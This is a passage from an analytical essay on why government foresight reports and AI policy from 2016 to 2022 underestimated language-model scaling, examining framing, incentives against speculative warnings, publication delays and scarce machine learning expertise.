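France reversed the approach six months later. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes how the French draft deleted Article 52a and gave providers some duties if their systems might serve a high-risk use. The member states then agreed to let the Commission specify those duties later, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. Parliament's version of June 2023 added obligations for generative models, and the briefing *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives ChatGPT as the example. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that in November 2023 France and Germany were among the states opposing stricter rules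 for the most powerful models.

The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. European law therefore uses training compute, one of the quantities in the scaling laws of January 2020, as a measure of what a model might do. During the talks, the Council of the EU concluded that general-purpose models needed more central oversight through a new AI Office. In April 2026, the Council was still negotiating how to divide the work between that office and national authorities when one company makes both a model and the system built on it (Council of the EU, 2026).

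This history shows that a set of categories can leave out a technology that was already public. It doesn't show that the Commission's staff had never heard of GPT-3, because sorting products by intended purpose is standard in European safety law, and a lawyer who knew all about language models might have started there too. Officials tried to close the gap after about seven months, when Slovenia proposed its change, a year before ChatGPT. By then eighteen member states had sent written comments on the first 29 articles, and each had a practical reason to ask how the rules would apply to real products. People who write foresight reports usually don't have that kind of help.

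### The frame that caught language models

If framing was the problem, officials and researchers who started from a question about text should have noticed language models sooner. Disinformation is a test case because propagandists need large amounts of believable writing.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to write misleading news or impersonate others. It released a version with 124 million parameters at once, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Alongside the staged release, researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gains were shrinking, but anyone following the debate about fake news could see that larger versions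 wrote more convincingly.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, then tested GPT-3 in detail. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, its researchers got free access to the model, which was not yet publicly available, and gave it six jobs from modern disinformation campaigns:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
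| Expanding a headline into a medium-length story | Did well, and consistently so after further training |
| Rewriting news articles to suit a different worldview | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
| Inventing new conspiracy narratives | Imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory easily, with unknown effect on followers |
| Writing messages to divide particular groups | Produced credible messages within minutes when working with a person, but used racist stereotypes |
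| Changing people's views | Shifted answers in a survey when people selected the messages |

In the last test, 1,171 Americans found GPT-3's statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. The share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short anti-sanctions messages written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers. The survey could not show whether the change lasted, and the human selection makes it hard to say how much of the effect was due to GPT-3. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) summarizes a later experiment in which GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda on the same six topics.

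CSET called its results a low-end estimate because an adversary with more money and fewer scruples could do better. It judged that China and Russia could deploy an algorithm like GPT and could almost certainly find the computing power to train one, though with more difficulty. Because machine-written text blended in, CSET advised going after the fake accounts that spread the messages instead of trying to detect whether a machine wrote them. Breaking Defense (2021) reported the work to defence readers and quoted the researchers' description of GPT as "autocomplete on steroids".

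Concern about fakes led researchers at CSET to language models while the evidence was fresh. That concern alone had not been enough for the National Intelligence Council, which warned about deep fakes two months earlier but left out machine-written text. The Commission also worried about fakes in April 2021, but listed only pictures, sound and video. CSET also had access to GPT-3 and staff who could run experiments on it.

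The disinformation frame did not lead directly to the scaling laws either. Ben Buchanan, one of the report's co-authors, told Axios for *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that GPT-3's real power was its ability to scale, by which he meant that an operator could try out many variants of a message. A policymaker could take the warning seriously and still expect only more and better spam. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of an October 2021 workshop, made the broader argument that research on general language tasks might produce new persuasive capabilities as a side effect, and that these were hard to anticipate.

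### Which came first, the frame or the forecast

Officials might have asked about robots and weapons because experts told them these were what AI could plausibly deliver, in which case the framing was a result of underestimating language models, not the cause. Frey and Osborne took their three obstacles to automation from the research literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, and machine learning researchers helped label the 70 occupations. The White House's description of AI as a collection of technologies for specific tasks repeated the Stanford panel's conclusion from three months earlier. If researchers had expected one program to write essays, code and legal memos, Frey and Osborne would have listed different occupations as safe.

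This account convincingly explains where the frames came from, but it explains less well why they lasted. By late 2019, surveyed researchers expected much faster progress in machine writing, but the old automation figures continued to circulate. Once an expert judgment is built into a classifier or a legal definition, the output stays the same until someone redoes the work, even if the experts change their minds. Redoing the jobs estimate would have meant reconsidering a few of the 70 marks, perhaps adding a rating for work with text, and running the program again.

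The remarks about code in 2013 and basic writing in 2016 are the best evidence that framing had an effect of its own. In both cases the authors knew something that their method did not account for, so a lack of expert knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of framing is harder to show in *Global Trends 2040*, because its pages on AI covered more than jobs and weapons. If a frame misled its authors, it was the broader idea of AI as a set of single-purpose tools, which is hard to separate from what most experts believed.

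## Reluctance to publish speculative claims

An official can read the scaling results, take them seriously and still leave them out, because a warning that turns out wrong may harm its author more than silence would. If this happened, the omissions came from incentives, and better advisers or broader questions would not have helped much, since officials already knew what they were leaving out.

### When a warning is worth giving

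A simple model with purely illustrative numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a development has probability *p* of happening. Society loses 20 units if it happens and nobody warned of it, and 1 unit in wasted preparation if an official warns of it and it doesn't happen. The average loss is then 20*p* with silence and 1 − *p* with a warning, so a warning is worth giving when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 5%).

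The official faces different penalties. If ministers and newspapers blame the official equally for a false alarm and for a miss, the official does best to warn only when the event is more than 50% likely. In general, if the penalty is *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss, the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *M*).

| Who bears the cost | False alarm | Miss | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 20 | 5% |
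| Official who gets equal blame for both | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Official who shares the blame for a miss | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Claims with a probability between 5% and 50% are worth knowing about, but the official in the second row never publishes them. At 30%, society's average loss is 6 units if the official stays silent and 0.7 if the official gives a warning. The third row may be more realistic. Most researchers and paid forecasters also underestimated language models, so an official who said nothing about them shared the mistake with many others, while one who raised a false alarm would have been wrong alone.

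In the model, an official must either warn or say nothing, which is too strict. US intelligence analysts have a standard scale of probability words, on which "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The National Intelligence Council used "probably", "most likely" and "almost certainly" throughout the technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040*. It could have included a claim it thought 30% likely and labelled it "unlikely".

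Foresight practitioners also use wild cards, which are events with a low probability and very large effects, for the bottom of the range. Authors usually put them in a box or a separate chapter, apart from the main forecast, so that they can raise a remote possibility without being accused of predicting it. The conjecture cards in the NATO report and the paragraph on existential risks in *Global Trends 2040* worked in much the same way. The National Intelligence Council wrote there that such events were "difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for", but that identifying them early could still provide some resilience. Society's 5% threshold rests on roughly the same reasoning.

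A report's wild-card box suits developments with a probability of perhaps 1%. A development with a probability of 30% is too likely for that box and too doubtful for the main text. A careful official in early 2021 might well have given large effects from continued scaling roughly that probability, which would have left those effects with no obvious place in the report.

### What makes a false alarm expensive

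Clearance by several departments makes speculative claims even harder to publish, because each reviewer can object to a claim and none has to defend it. For example, if four departments review a draft and each independently has an 80% chance of accepting a contestable sentence, that sentence has a 41% chance of surviving. A safe sentence that each would accept 95% of the time has an 81% chance. According to the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency subcommittee developed the White House report of October 2016, and the council's Committee on Technology then reviewed it and concurred with its contents. This does not show what, if anything, the review removed.

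Foresight offices also have reason to worry about their own survival. The UK Government Office for Science commissioned the School of International Futures to study foresight in eight countries. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) found that in Canada, people often saw foresight as "remote to decision-making", although it was gaining credibility. Health Canada opened a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009. New Zealand set up a Commission for the Future under a 1977 law and disbanded it in 1982. More recently, its tax department cut the size and prominence of a strategy unit that used foresight methods. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, part of perhaps the most admired foresight system, deliberately seeks to influence policy so that it keeps its support.

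Canada's central foresight unit, Policy Horizons, judges its influence partly by what senior officials think of its work and by how many requests it gets from departments. This gives it a motive to write what departments already find useful. But the School of International Futures reports no case of a government closing a unit for being too speculative, and Policy Horizons has outlasted several administrations while studying subjects as speculative as the merging of biology with digital technology.

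AI carried particular risks for a cautious author because it had disappointed governments before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of the field for a British research council, and cuts in funding followed. Researchers remembered such episodes. When the White House asked for public comments in 2016, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned that exaggerated hopes led to disappointment, then to a backlash against research and fewer innovations. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces this response and others. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organization that works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

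Several respondents also objected to anything that sounded like science fiction. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", and asked officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms unless the risk was quantifiable. The main American association of AI researchers complained of "false perceptions of threat". *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), from the think tank ITIF, urged policymakers not to succumb to "alarmist narratives". On the other side, a Boeing employee wrote that AGI had dubious benefits and ominous consequences, and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics to address long-term dangers. MIRI chose its excerpts for their bearing on safety, so they don't show how the 161 responses divided overall.

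Nearly all of these complaints were about predictions of danger. A forecast that language models would improve is a much milder claim, but a reviewer who associated rapid AI progress with killer robots might have treated it the same way.

### Hibbard's suspicion

Six weeks after the White House report, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the most direct accusation of deliberate understatement. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he objected to the report's remark that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the very smart people in the White House science office knew they were underestimating AI's impact and did so "to avoid alarming the public".

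Hibbard is guessing about motive. He cites no draft, email or conversation, and infers what officials believed from how clever they were. A simpler explanation is that they believed what they published. Most researchers at the time also thought general AI was decades away.

The text of the White House report also counts against him. It described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors and humans might lose control over their destiny or go extinct. Anyone trying to keep the public calm would have cut that passage. In a *Wired* interview quoted by MIRI, President Obama also discussed AGI, which he thought was still a reasonably long way off, but he saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show it coming.

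*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report, said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same measures whether or not the fears were justified. If that is right, there is little to gain from publishing a frightening forecast. The argument was reasonable in 2016, but it did not apply to the scaling of language models in 2020. An official who expected the models to keep improving had reason to take measures that a sceptic would not, such as tracking training compute.

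Hibbard was more perceptive about the technology than about the officials. In the same short essay, published more than three years before GPT-3, he wrote that the richest companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people, and he worried about how such companions might manipulate their users.

### A request to take AGI seriously

In September 2020 three organizations outside government asked the US National Security Commission on AI to take AGI seriously in its final report: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they asked intelligence and security agencies to put more emphasis on emerging technologies in their forecasts. They criticized the 2017 edition of *Global Trends*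 for treating AI more as a labour-market issue than a security one. They also wrote that the possible arrival of AGI "in coming years or decades" deserved particular attention because of its great risk and uncertainty.

Most of their fifteen pages dealt with other matters, and the commission's final report of March 2021 covers several of them:

| Request in September 2020 | Outcome in March 2021 |
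|---|---|
| Work with rivals as well as allies to reduce the risk of accidental war | The commission urged steps with both allies and competitors |
| Keep people in charge of AI systems that control nuclear weapons | The commission called for a clear policy that only humans may authorize nuclear use |
| Test military systems for rare but catastrophic failures | A chapter on testing and reliability |
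| Use AI against pandemics and climate change | Pandemics and natural disasters among the examples of future uses |
| Give AGI particular attention in official forecasts | A short passage on more general AI |

The overlap does not prove influence. GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI quoted the commission's earlier publications with approval on ethics training and testing, so the commission was already moving that way. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of the chapter on testing, also gave the commission's own reasons, stressing that leaders would not adopt unreliable systems and that Congress would not fund them.

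In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that more general AI would have an enormous economic, social and security impact if anyone achieved it, and that the United States should not shy away from pursuing it. But it described the necessary breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", stating this late date as flatly as the White House had in 2016. If a norm against speculation keeps out only early dates, official reports will lean towards late ones.

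The commission also cited GPT-3. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, said that few people would have predicted the recent breakthroughs in language five years earlier. It said machines could now produce text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and the commissioners saw no slowdown ahead. This language suggests that the commission was willing to sound excited. The January draft adds that such systems could answer questions and write code from a verbal description.

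The commissioners did not revise their general picture of AI to account for GPT-3. In a note on the limits of machine learning, NSCAI listed a need for large amounts of labelled data and an inability to generalize from one task to related ones. Two notes later it cited the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose title contradicts the second limit and whose method contradicts the first. The January draft has the same problem in its passage on general AI, where NSCAI wrote that people, unlike machines, learn without labelled examples and apply skills from one task to another. For the coming decade it looked to hybrid techniques, smaller datasets and better ways of organizing common-sense knowledge, and it did not consider what a larger GPT-3 might do. Reluctance to publish is a poor explanation for this failure to extrapolate, because the commission had already published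 the surprising part.

The three organizations that asked for more attention to AGI did not mention GPT-3 or the scaling law either, although GPT-3 had come out four months earlier. They supported their sentence on AGI with a magazine article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. They wrote that further innovation might one day remove AI's need for labelled data, although GPT-3 had already been trained without it. They also cautioned the commission against relying too much on projections and scenarios, and preferred institutions that could adapt. No government department cleared their text, and nobody would have been surprised to find bold claims about AI in it. They still left out the best evidence for their own position, so fear of clearance cannot be the main reason that officials left it out.

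### The speculation that got through

*Global Trends 2040* speculates a good deal about other fields. Besides printed body parts, the National Intelligence Council listed animals that grow organs for human patients, human embryos modified for a broad range of traits, and machines that augment human thought. It suggested that DNA data storage would have practically unlimited capacity. Its new materials included programmable matter, which changes its shape or other properties on command. It thought privacy and anonymity might effectively disappear, and that governments would probably be routinely assembling and manufacturing things in orbit by 2040.

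Some of these passages describe possibilities rather than forecasts, and the chapter opens by warning that timelines are uncertain. Even so, nobody could have supported most of these passages with a curve linking investment to performance.

The council was also willing to extrapolate. It estimated that biotechnology might affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040 by projecting the sector's past growth, relative to the whole economy, forward two decades. By the American measure, biotechnology made up about 5.1% of the US economy in 2019, and reaching 20% in 21 years would require it to outgrow the economy by nearly 7% a year. Some European and UN estimates start from about 10% because they use a broader definition of the sector, which lowers the required margin to a little over 3%. "Affecting" economic activity may also be a looser standard than making it up. Even so, estimating the loss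 of the next language model required a shorter extrapolation.

The same chapter's mention of "runaway AI" is hard to reconcile with a general fear of ridicule, since it resembles a film plot more than anything else on the page does. The National Intelligence Council listed it under "anthropomorphic risks", presumably meaning anthropogenic (caused by humans). The slip was still there after review, which suggests that nobody checked the paragraph very strictly.

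Reluctance could still have been selective. After the success of the COVID-19 vaccines, an official could speculate about biotechnology without embarrassment, while AI still had a history of broken promises. This explanation is plausible but harder to test, because it depends on which subjects seemed respectable to the authors, and that depended largely on what they had heard from experts.

The British government went further than the Americans. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with those of people. The strategy conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction, but said concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. So a large government could approve a statement on a highly speculative subject for publication more than a year before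 ChatGPT.

The strategy's sentence on AGI had little effect at first. In July 2022 the government published its plans for regulating AI and asked regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. It did not announce its £100 million taskforce on large general-purpose models until April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The sentence on AGI also drew little attention to language models, and Blair and Hague later complained that the strategy had barely mentioned them, if at all. The government had published a statement about an abstract long-term danger more readily than one about a measured trend that was already under way.

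American officials later lost some of their caution. In November 2024, a commission set up by Congress to study relations with China made a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a forum on AGI and national security that the Federation and the Future of Life Institute held in the Capitol in September 2025. Officials presumably still needed clearance to publish and still risked blame, so the change is better explained by what they had seen language models do.

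Timidity is not the only reason to avoid the term AGI, though. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the White House for leaving the term out of that year's AI Action Plan, arguing that it lacks a clear definition and distracts from the questions that should guide policy. An official in 2020 could have held the same view and still written about language models, which were easy to define.

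### How speculative the trend was

Whether a forecast based on the scaling law counted as speculation depends on how much it was meant to predict. An official in early 2021 could have made three claims, each going further than the one before. The probabilities are again only illustrative:

| Claim | Chance, if the previous claims hold | Chance that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| With ten times the computing power, a language model's loss falls by about a tenth | 90% | 90% |
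| At least one company pays for such a model within a few years | 70% | 63% |
| Models of this kind take over much office work by 2040 | 50% | 32% |

An official who gets equal blame for both kinds of error would print the first two claims and drop the third. Even the official with a 75% threshold could print the first, because it is only about what would happen if somebody paid for a larger model. The third claim, at 32%, is far above society's threshold of 5% but below both officials' thresholds. Incentives can therefore explain why there was no forecast of language models' economic effects, but not why there was no statement that the models improved predictably with size.

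A sceptical reviewer could fairly have objected to that sentence because OpenAI had a commercial interest, no theory explained the trend, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to reach a limit not far beyond GPT-3. But governments had relied for decades on projections of chip performance that also rested on past trends and the plans of companies with a commercial interest. The National Intelligence Council faced a similar difficulty when it forecast 64 billion connected devices, and it opened the sentence with "By some estimates", which left responsibility for the number with its source. Foresight reports could have introduced the scaling law with the same phrase.

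## Delay between research and official reports

Officials who were willing to publish the scaling law still had to learn of it in time. Research results pass through several people before they appear in an official report, and AI can change considerably in the meantime. If delay was the problem, foresight reports accurately described AI as it had been a year or two earlier.

### From experiment to cleared report

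Researchers run an experiment, write it up and usually post a preprint. Referees then review the paper for a journal or conference, and a database indexes the published version. A foresight team finds it through a search or a literature review and writes a draft, which senior officials have to clear.

Companies seldom say when an experiment ended, so the delay between experiment and preprint is hard to measure, but several later steps have known dates. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in May 2020, and a peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper for that December. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, searches the scientific literature for early signs of new technologies. Its 2019 search, run from May to August, covered articles published up to the end of 2018.

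| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint to peer-reviewed paper | GPT-3, May to December 2020 | About 6 months |
| End of the data to the search | JRC, 2019 | 4 to 8 months |
| Last expert briefing to publication | JASON, July 2016 to January 2017 | 6 months |
| Start of an inquiry to its report | House of Lords committee, June 2017 to April 2018 | 10 months |
| Draft to final report | National Security Commission on AI, January to March 2021 | 2 months |

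A result that goes through peer review, a database search and then six to ten months of official work takes roughly one and a half to two years to reach readers. But officials don't have to wait for every step, and could have read the GPT-3 preprint on the day it appeared.

Readers rely on a report until the next one comes out, and there is no standard interval between updates. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and describes very diverse practices, from the work of government units to international initiatives. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (2015), from the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, distinguishes continuous scanning, often with a regular newsletter, from scans repeated at intervals such as five years and from one-off scans for a specific purpose. The JRC publishes its scan about once a year,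 while the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* every four years.

### How fast the evidence ages

If training compute doubles every six months, it doubles three times in 18 months. A report based on evidence that is 18 months old would therefore describe systems trained with one-eighth of the compute of the newest ones.

Current estimates make the gap slightly larger. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows about elevenfold in 18 months.

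The estimated doubling time has changed over the years, partly because researchers have measured different things. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An official who relied on that figure in 2020 would have expected compute to grow 39-fold in 18 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling roughly every six months, but it covers notable AI models of all kinds. The difference between six months and 5.2 months therefore doesn't show that growth has sped up. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027.

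The interval between editions can matter more than the delay before publication. The last row of the table below adds a four-year wait for the next edition to evidence that was already 18 months old. The final column applies the 2020 formula for using training compute efficiently to the six-month doubling time.

| Age of the evidence | Growth in compute if it doubles every six months | Growth at fivefold a year | Fall in loss |
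|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 2.2-fold | 3% |
| 18 months | 8-fold | 11-fold | 10% |
| 5½ years | 2,048-fold | About 7,000-fold | 32% |

Large jumps don't show up in these averages. According to the abstract of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). A team that stopped reviewing research in April 2020 would have missed this increase by a few weeks.

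Delay makes a description of current AI systems out of date, but it badly damages a forecast only if the forecast assumes that those systems will stay as they are. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* forecast the number of connected devices in 2025 from a 2018 count. That count was more than two years old when the report came out, but its age mattered little because the forecast allowed for growth. The council could have allowed for growth in training compute in the same way.

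### What a journal database leaves out

Some of the scaling evidence never entered the peer-reviewed literature at all, so a team that waited for it there would have waited forever.

| Work | First public version | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu study | Preprint, December 2017 | None |
| GPT-2 | Company website, February 2019 | None |
| *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* | Preprint, September 2019 | Conference, spring 2020 |
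| Scaling law for language models | Preprint, January 2020 | None |
| GPT-3 | Preprint, May 2020 | Conference, December 2020 |

The JRC's scanning software, TIM, processes publications, patents and research projects, according to OVTT's *TIM Analytics* (March 2021). The version called TIM Technology takes peer-reviewed publications from Scopus, patents from Patstat and EU-funded projects from Cordis. Patents are a slow source because patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. The Text Mining and Analysis Competence Centre's *Deliverables and Tools*, a JRC web page from February 2024, also lists a free tool that includes preprints from arXiv. But for its 2019, 2020 and 2021 scans, the JRC used Scopus alone to detect new technologies, and added patents and projects only when it examined what it had found.

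TIM looks for weak signals, meaning early signs of a new technology. The software extracts millions of terms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of recent articles, then searches the database for each term. To rank the results, it calculates what the JRC calls activeness:

activeness[2019–2021] = documents from 2019–2021 ÷ documents from 1996–2021

If 60 papers use a term and 54 of them appeared in the last three years, the term's activeness is 90%. The JRC then removes small, incoherent or mistaken groups of papers using both software and manual checks.

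This is a reasonable way to spot a new material or drug, which usually comes with a new name, but it is less suited to scaling. "Language model" was already a common term in speech recognition in the 1990s, so the older papers would lower its activeness even if the newer ones described something very different. The JRC warns of the opposite error, in which an old technology looks new because it has a new name. Activeness also measures how many papers researchers write about a subject, not how well the technology works, so a hundredfold increase in the size of a model could appear in the database as a single paper.

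The results show how slow this method can be. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019) listed 256 signals, ten of them about neural networks. These included residual networks (introduced in 2015), generative adversarial networks (2014) and long short-term memory (1997). The transformer was not listed, although it was 18 months old when the data ended. The software detects a technique only after many other groups have taken it up, and few groups could afford to repeat OpenAI's largest experiments. The JRC team did write that generative adversarial networks could learn to produce prose as well as images, music and speech, so it had noticed machine writing but associated it with a different design.

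For the next edition, the JRC searched articles up to the end of 2020. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny et al., 2021) reported 75 individual signals, including deepfakes, images generated from text and a type of network for summarizing documents. None was about large language models. But the team had found so many signals related to neural networks that it combined them into one cluster, which may have included language models.

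The same scan showed that journals can cover a new subject quickly. About a year after doctors identified COVID-19, the scan found 106 signals related to the virus, with more than 35,000 publications between them. Two of the signals were the names of preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv. The software did not search these servers, but so many journal articles mentioned them that their names looked like emerging technologies.

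Delay and coverage are not enough to explain the omission in the following edition. The JRC ran the search in early 2022, two years after the scaling law was published. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2022) lists 93 signals, among them health chatbots, the detection of fake news, and few-shot learning for recognizing objects in images. One signal was a video-compression standard completed in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 preprint, so the database was recent enough to include developments of that age. The team reported also detecting numerous signals related to neural networks, but these "have not been considered for the purpose of this report".

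Eulaerts and colleagues gave no reason for setting neural networks aside. They may have thought the method too well known to count as a weak signal, which would be a fair reading of the term. Language models could then be missed, because the general method was too familiar for the list and the newest results were too recent or too few to stand out. Adding preprints to the database would have helped detect those results, but it would not have addressed the decision to leave out neural networks. The JRC has since added patents to its detection method, but not preprints, according to the summary of *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024*.

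### Testing the explanation by date

Delay explains little about the reports of 2016 to 2018. The White House and JASON published before the Baidu study. The House of Lords committee published four months after it, so its members could have read one preprint with a scaling law for language modelling, which related error to the amount of training data. GPT-2 and the formulas relating a language model's loss to its size and training compute came after these reports.

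For the reports of 2020 and 2021, the useful comparison is between the publication date and the age of the evidence inside:

| Report | Published | Recent evidence it used | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reding and Eaton, for NATO | March 2020 | Technology summaries from February 2019 | 13 months |
| National Intelligence Council | March 2021 | COVID-19 deaths "as of early 2021" | Weeks |
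| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | GPT-3 preprint, May 2020 | 10 months |

Delay fits the NATO report best, and Gaub's European outlook of April 2019 has a similar excuse.

Publication delay is a weaker excuse for *Global Trends 2040*, which left out GPT-3 partly because the National Intelligence Council did not make it a priority. If the council had relied only on peer-reviewed papers for its evidence on AI, it would not have learned of GPT-3 until December 2020, probably too late for a report due in March. But it updated the report's COVID-19 death toll within weeks of publication, so it could also have added a sentence on GPT-3 at some point in the preceding nine months.

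The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) shows that an official body could move faster. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) already described what systems like GPT-3 could do, less than eight months after the preprint and about a month after the conference. The commission also published its work in instalments, which gave it regular chances to add new evidence. In October 2020, it released an interim report with 80 draft recommendations (Edwards 2020, *AI National Security Commission Presents 80 Recommendations in Interim Report*).

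### New footnotes and old judgments

Having the evidence in time did not always change people's conclusions. The commission cited GPT-3 but still listed a need for labelled data among the limits of machine learning. Machine learning researchers, who read preprints as they come out, hardly changed their forecasts of human-level AI between 2016 and 2022. A faster literature review would have given officials newer papers to cite, but it might not have changed their views.

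The commission could still be said to have suffered from delay, even though it read the GPT-3 paper quickly. GPT-3 appeared when the commission was already well into its work, and by October 2020 many of its recommendations existed in draft. Rethinking a report of several hundred pages takes months, compared with an afternoon to add a citation. Evidence that arrives late in a project may well end up in a footnote because there is no time to work out its consequences.

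That could explain why the commission did not rebuild its report around language models. It is a less convincing explanation for the passage on labelled data, which appeared two notes away from the citation of GPT-3. One sentence would have corrected the passage, if somebody had noticed the contradiction.

Seeing such a contradiction is a different task from collecting papers. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) similarly distinguishes scanning, which can be an automated search for information about new science and technology, from debate and strategy building. The OECD's review of 129 exercises also identifies interpreting early signals as one of the main difficulties. An official who had read about the scaling law in 2020 still had to recognize that a 5% fall in loss for each doubling in model size had implications for the economy of 2040.

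Faster reviewing would probably have made the most difference to the NATO report. Reding and Eaton suspected that AI research was reaching a plateau. If they had published six months later, they would have had to defend that view against GPT-3. They might have kept it, as many researchers did, but they could not have left language models out of the argument so easily.

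## Lack of machine learning expertise inside government

On this explanation, hardly anyone in government had trained a language model. Anyone with that experience could have spotted the commission's mistake about labelled data. Officials relied on outsiders to tell them which papers mattered, and could not easily check what they were told.

### What one specialist could have done in 2020

A machine learning specialist could have used GPT-2 to check the scaling law. By November 2019 anyone could download all four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and run even the largest on a good desktop graphics card. The January 2020 formula predicts that the loss falls by 17% to 20% from the smallest to the largest, depending on which parameters are counted. The specialist could have run all four on text the models had not been trained on, such as recent parliamentary debates, and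 compared the results with the prediction. The match would have been rough, since some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. But a ministry would have learned from a week's work whether the trend was real, without relying on OpenAI's word.

GPT-3 was harder to access, because OpenAI admitted outside users only by application. CSET's researchers obtained access, and a government office could at least have applied. Even without access, a specialist could have worked from the GPT-3 paper, which gave results for eight model sizes. Plotted against training compute, some scores climb steadily, while others, such as addition, stay flat and then jump. Scores hardly change on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest model did no better than chance.

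A machine learning specialist inside government would probably have been most useful in meetings with outside advisers. When Reding and Eaton wrote for NATO that they suspected research was reaching a plateau, the specialist could have asked them at what model size they expected the loss to stop falling. When an enthusiast promised human-level AI from a bigger GPT-3, the specialist could have brought up the test on word meanings.

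One official could not have found everything, because some findings required experiments that no ministry was going to run. DeepMind, for example, trained more than 400 models before it could correct what the scaling law implied about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data.

### How scarce the specialists were

Pay was an obstacle. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit in 2016, so it had to disclose its highest salaries. Its tax filing showed that it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million that year. The main US federal pay scale stopped at about $160,000, roughly a twelfth as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because some research agencies could pay more under special rules and a foresight team did not need a researcher of Sutskever's standing.

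Few new AI PhDs went into government. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, about 65% of the people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2021 went into industry, 28% into universities and 0.7% into government. With a few hundred such doctorates a year, 0.7% is two or three people across all the departments and agencies of both countries.

But this work did not require a doctorate in AI. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist, and power laws are familiar to any physicist. The US Department of Energy's laboratories employed thousands of physicists. One of those laboratories, Oak Ridge, ran Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer until June 2020, which had more than 27,000 graphics processors of the type OpenAI used for GPT-3. Summit could do about 3 × 10^18 of the relevant calculations a second at its peak. At a fifth of that speed, it would have finished the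 3 × 10^23 calculations for GPT-3 in about six days. The US government therefore owned a machine that could have trained GPT-3, but it would also have needed engineers who could keep thousands of processors working on one language model and an official who saw a reason to train one.

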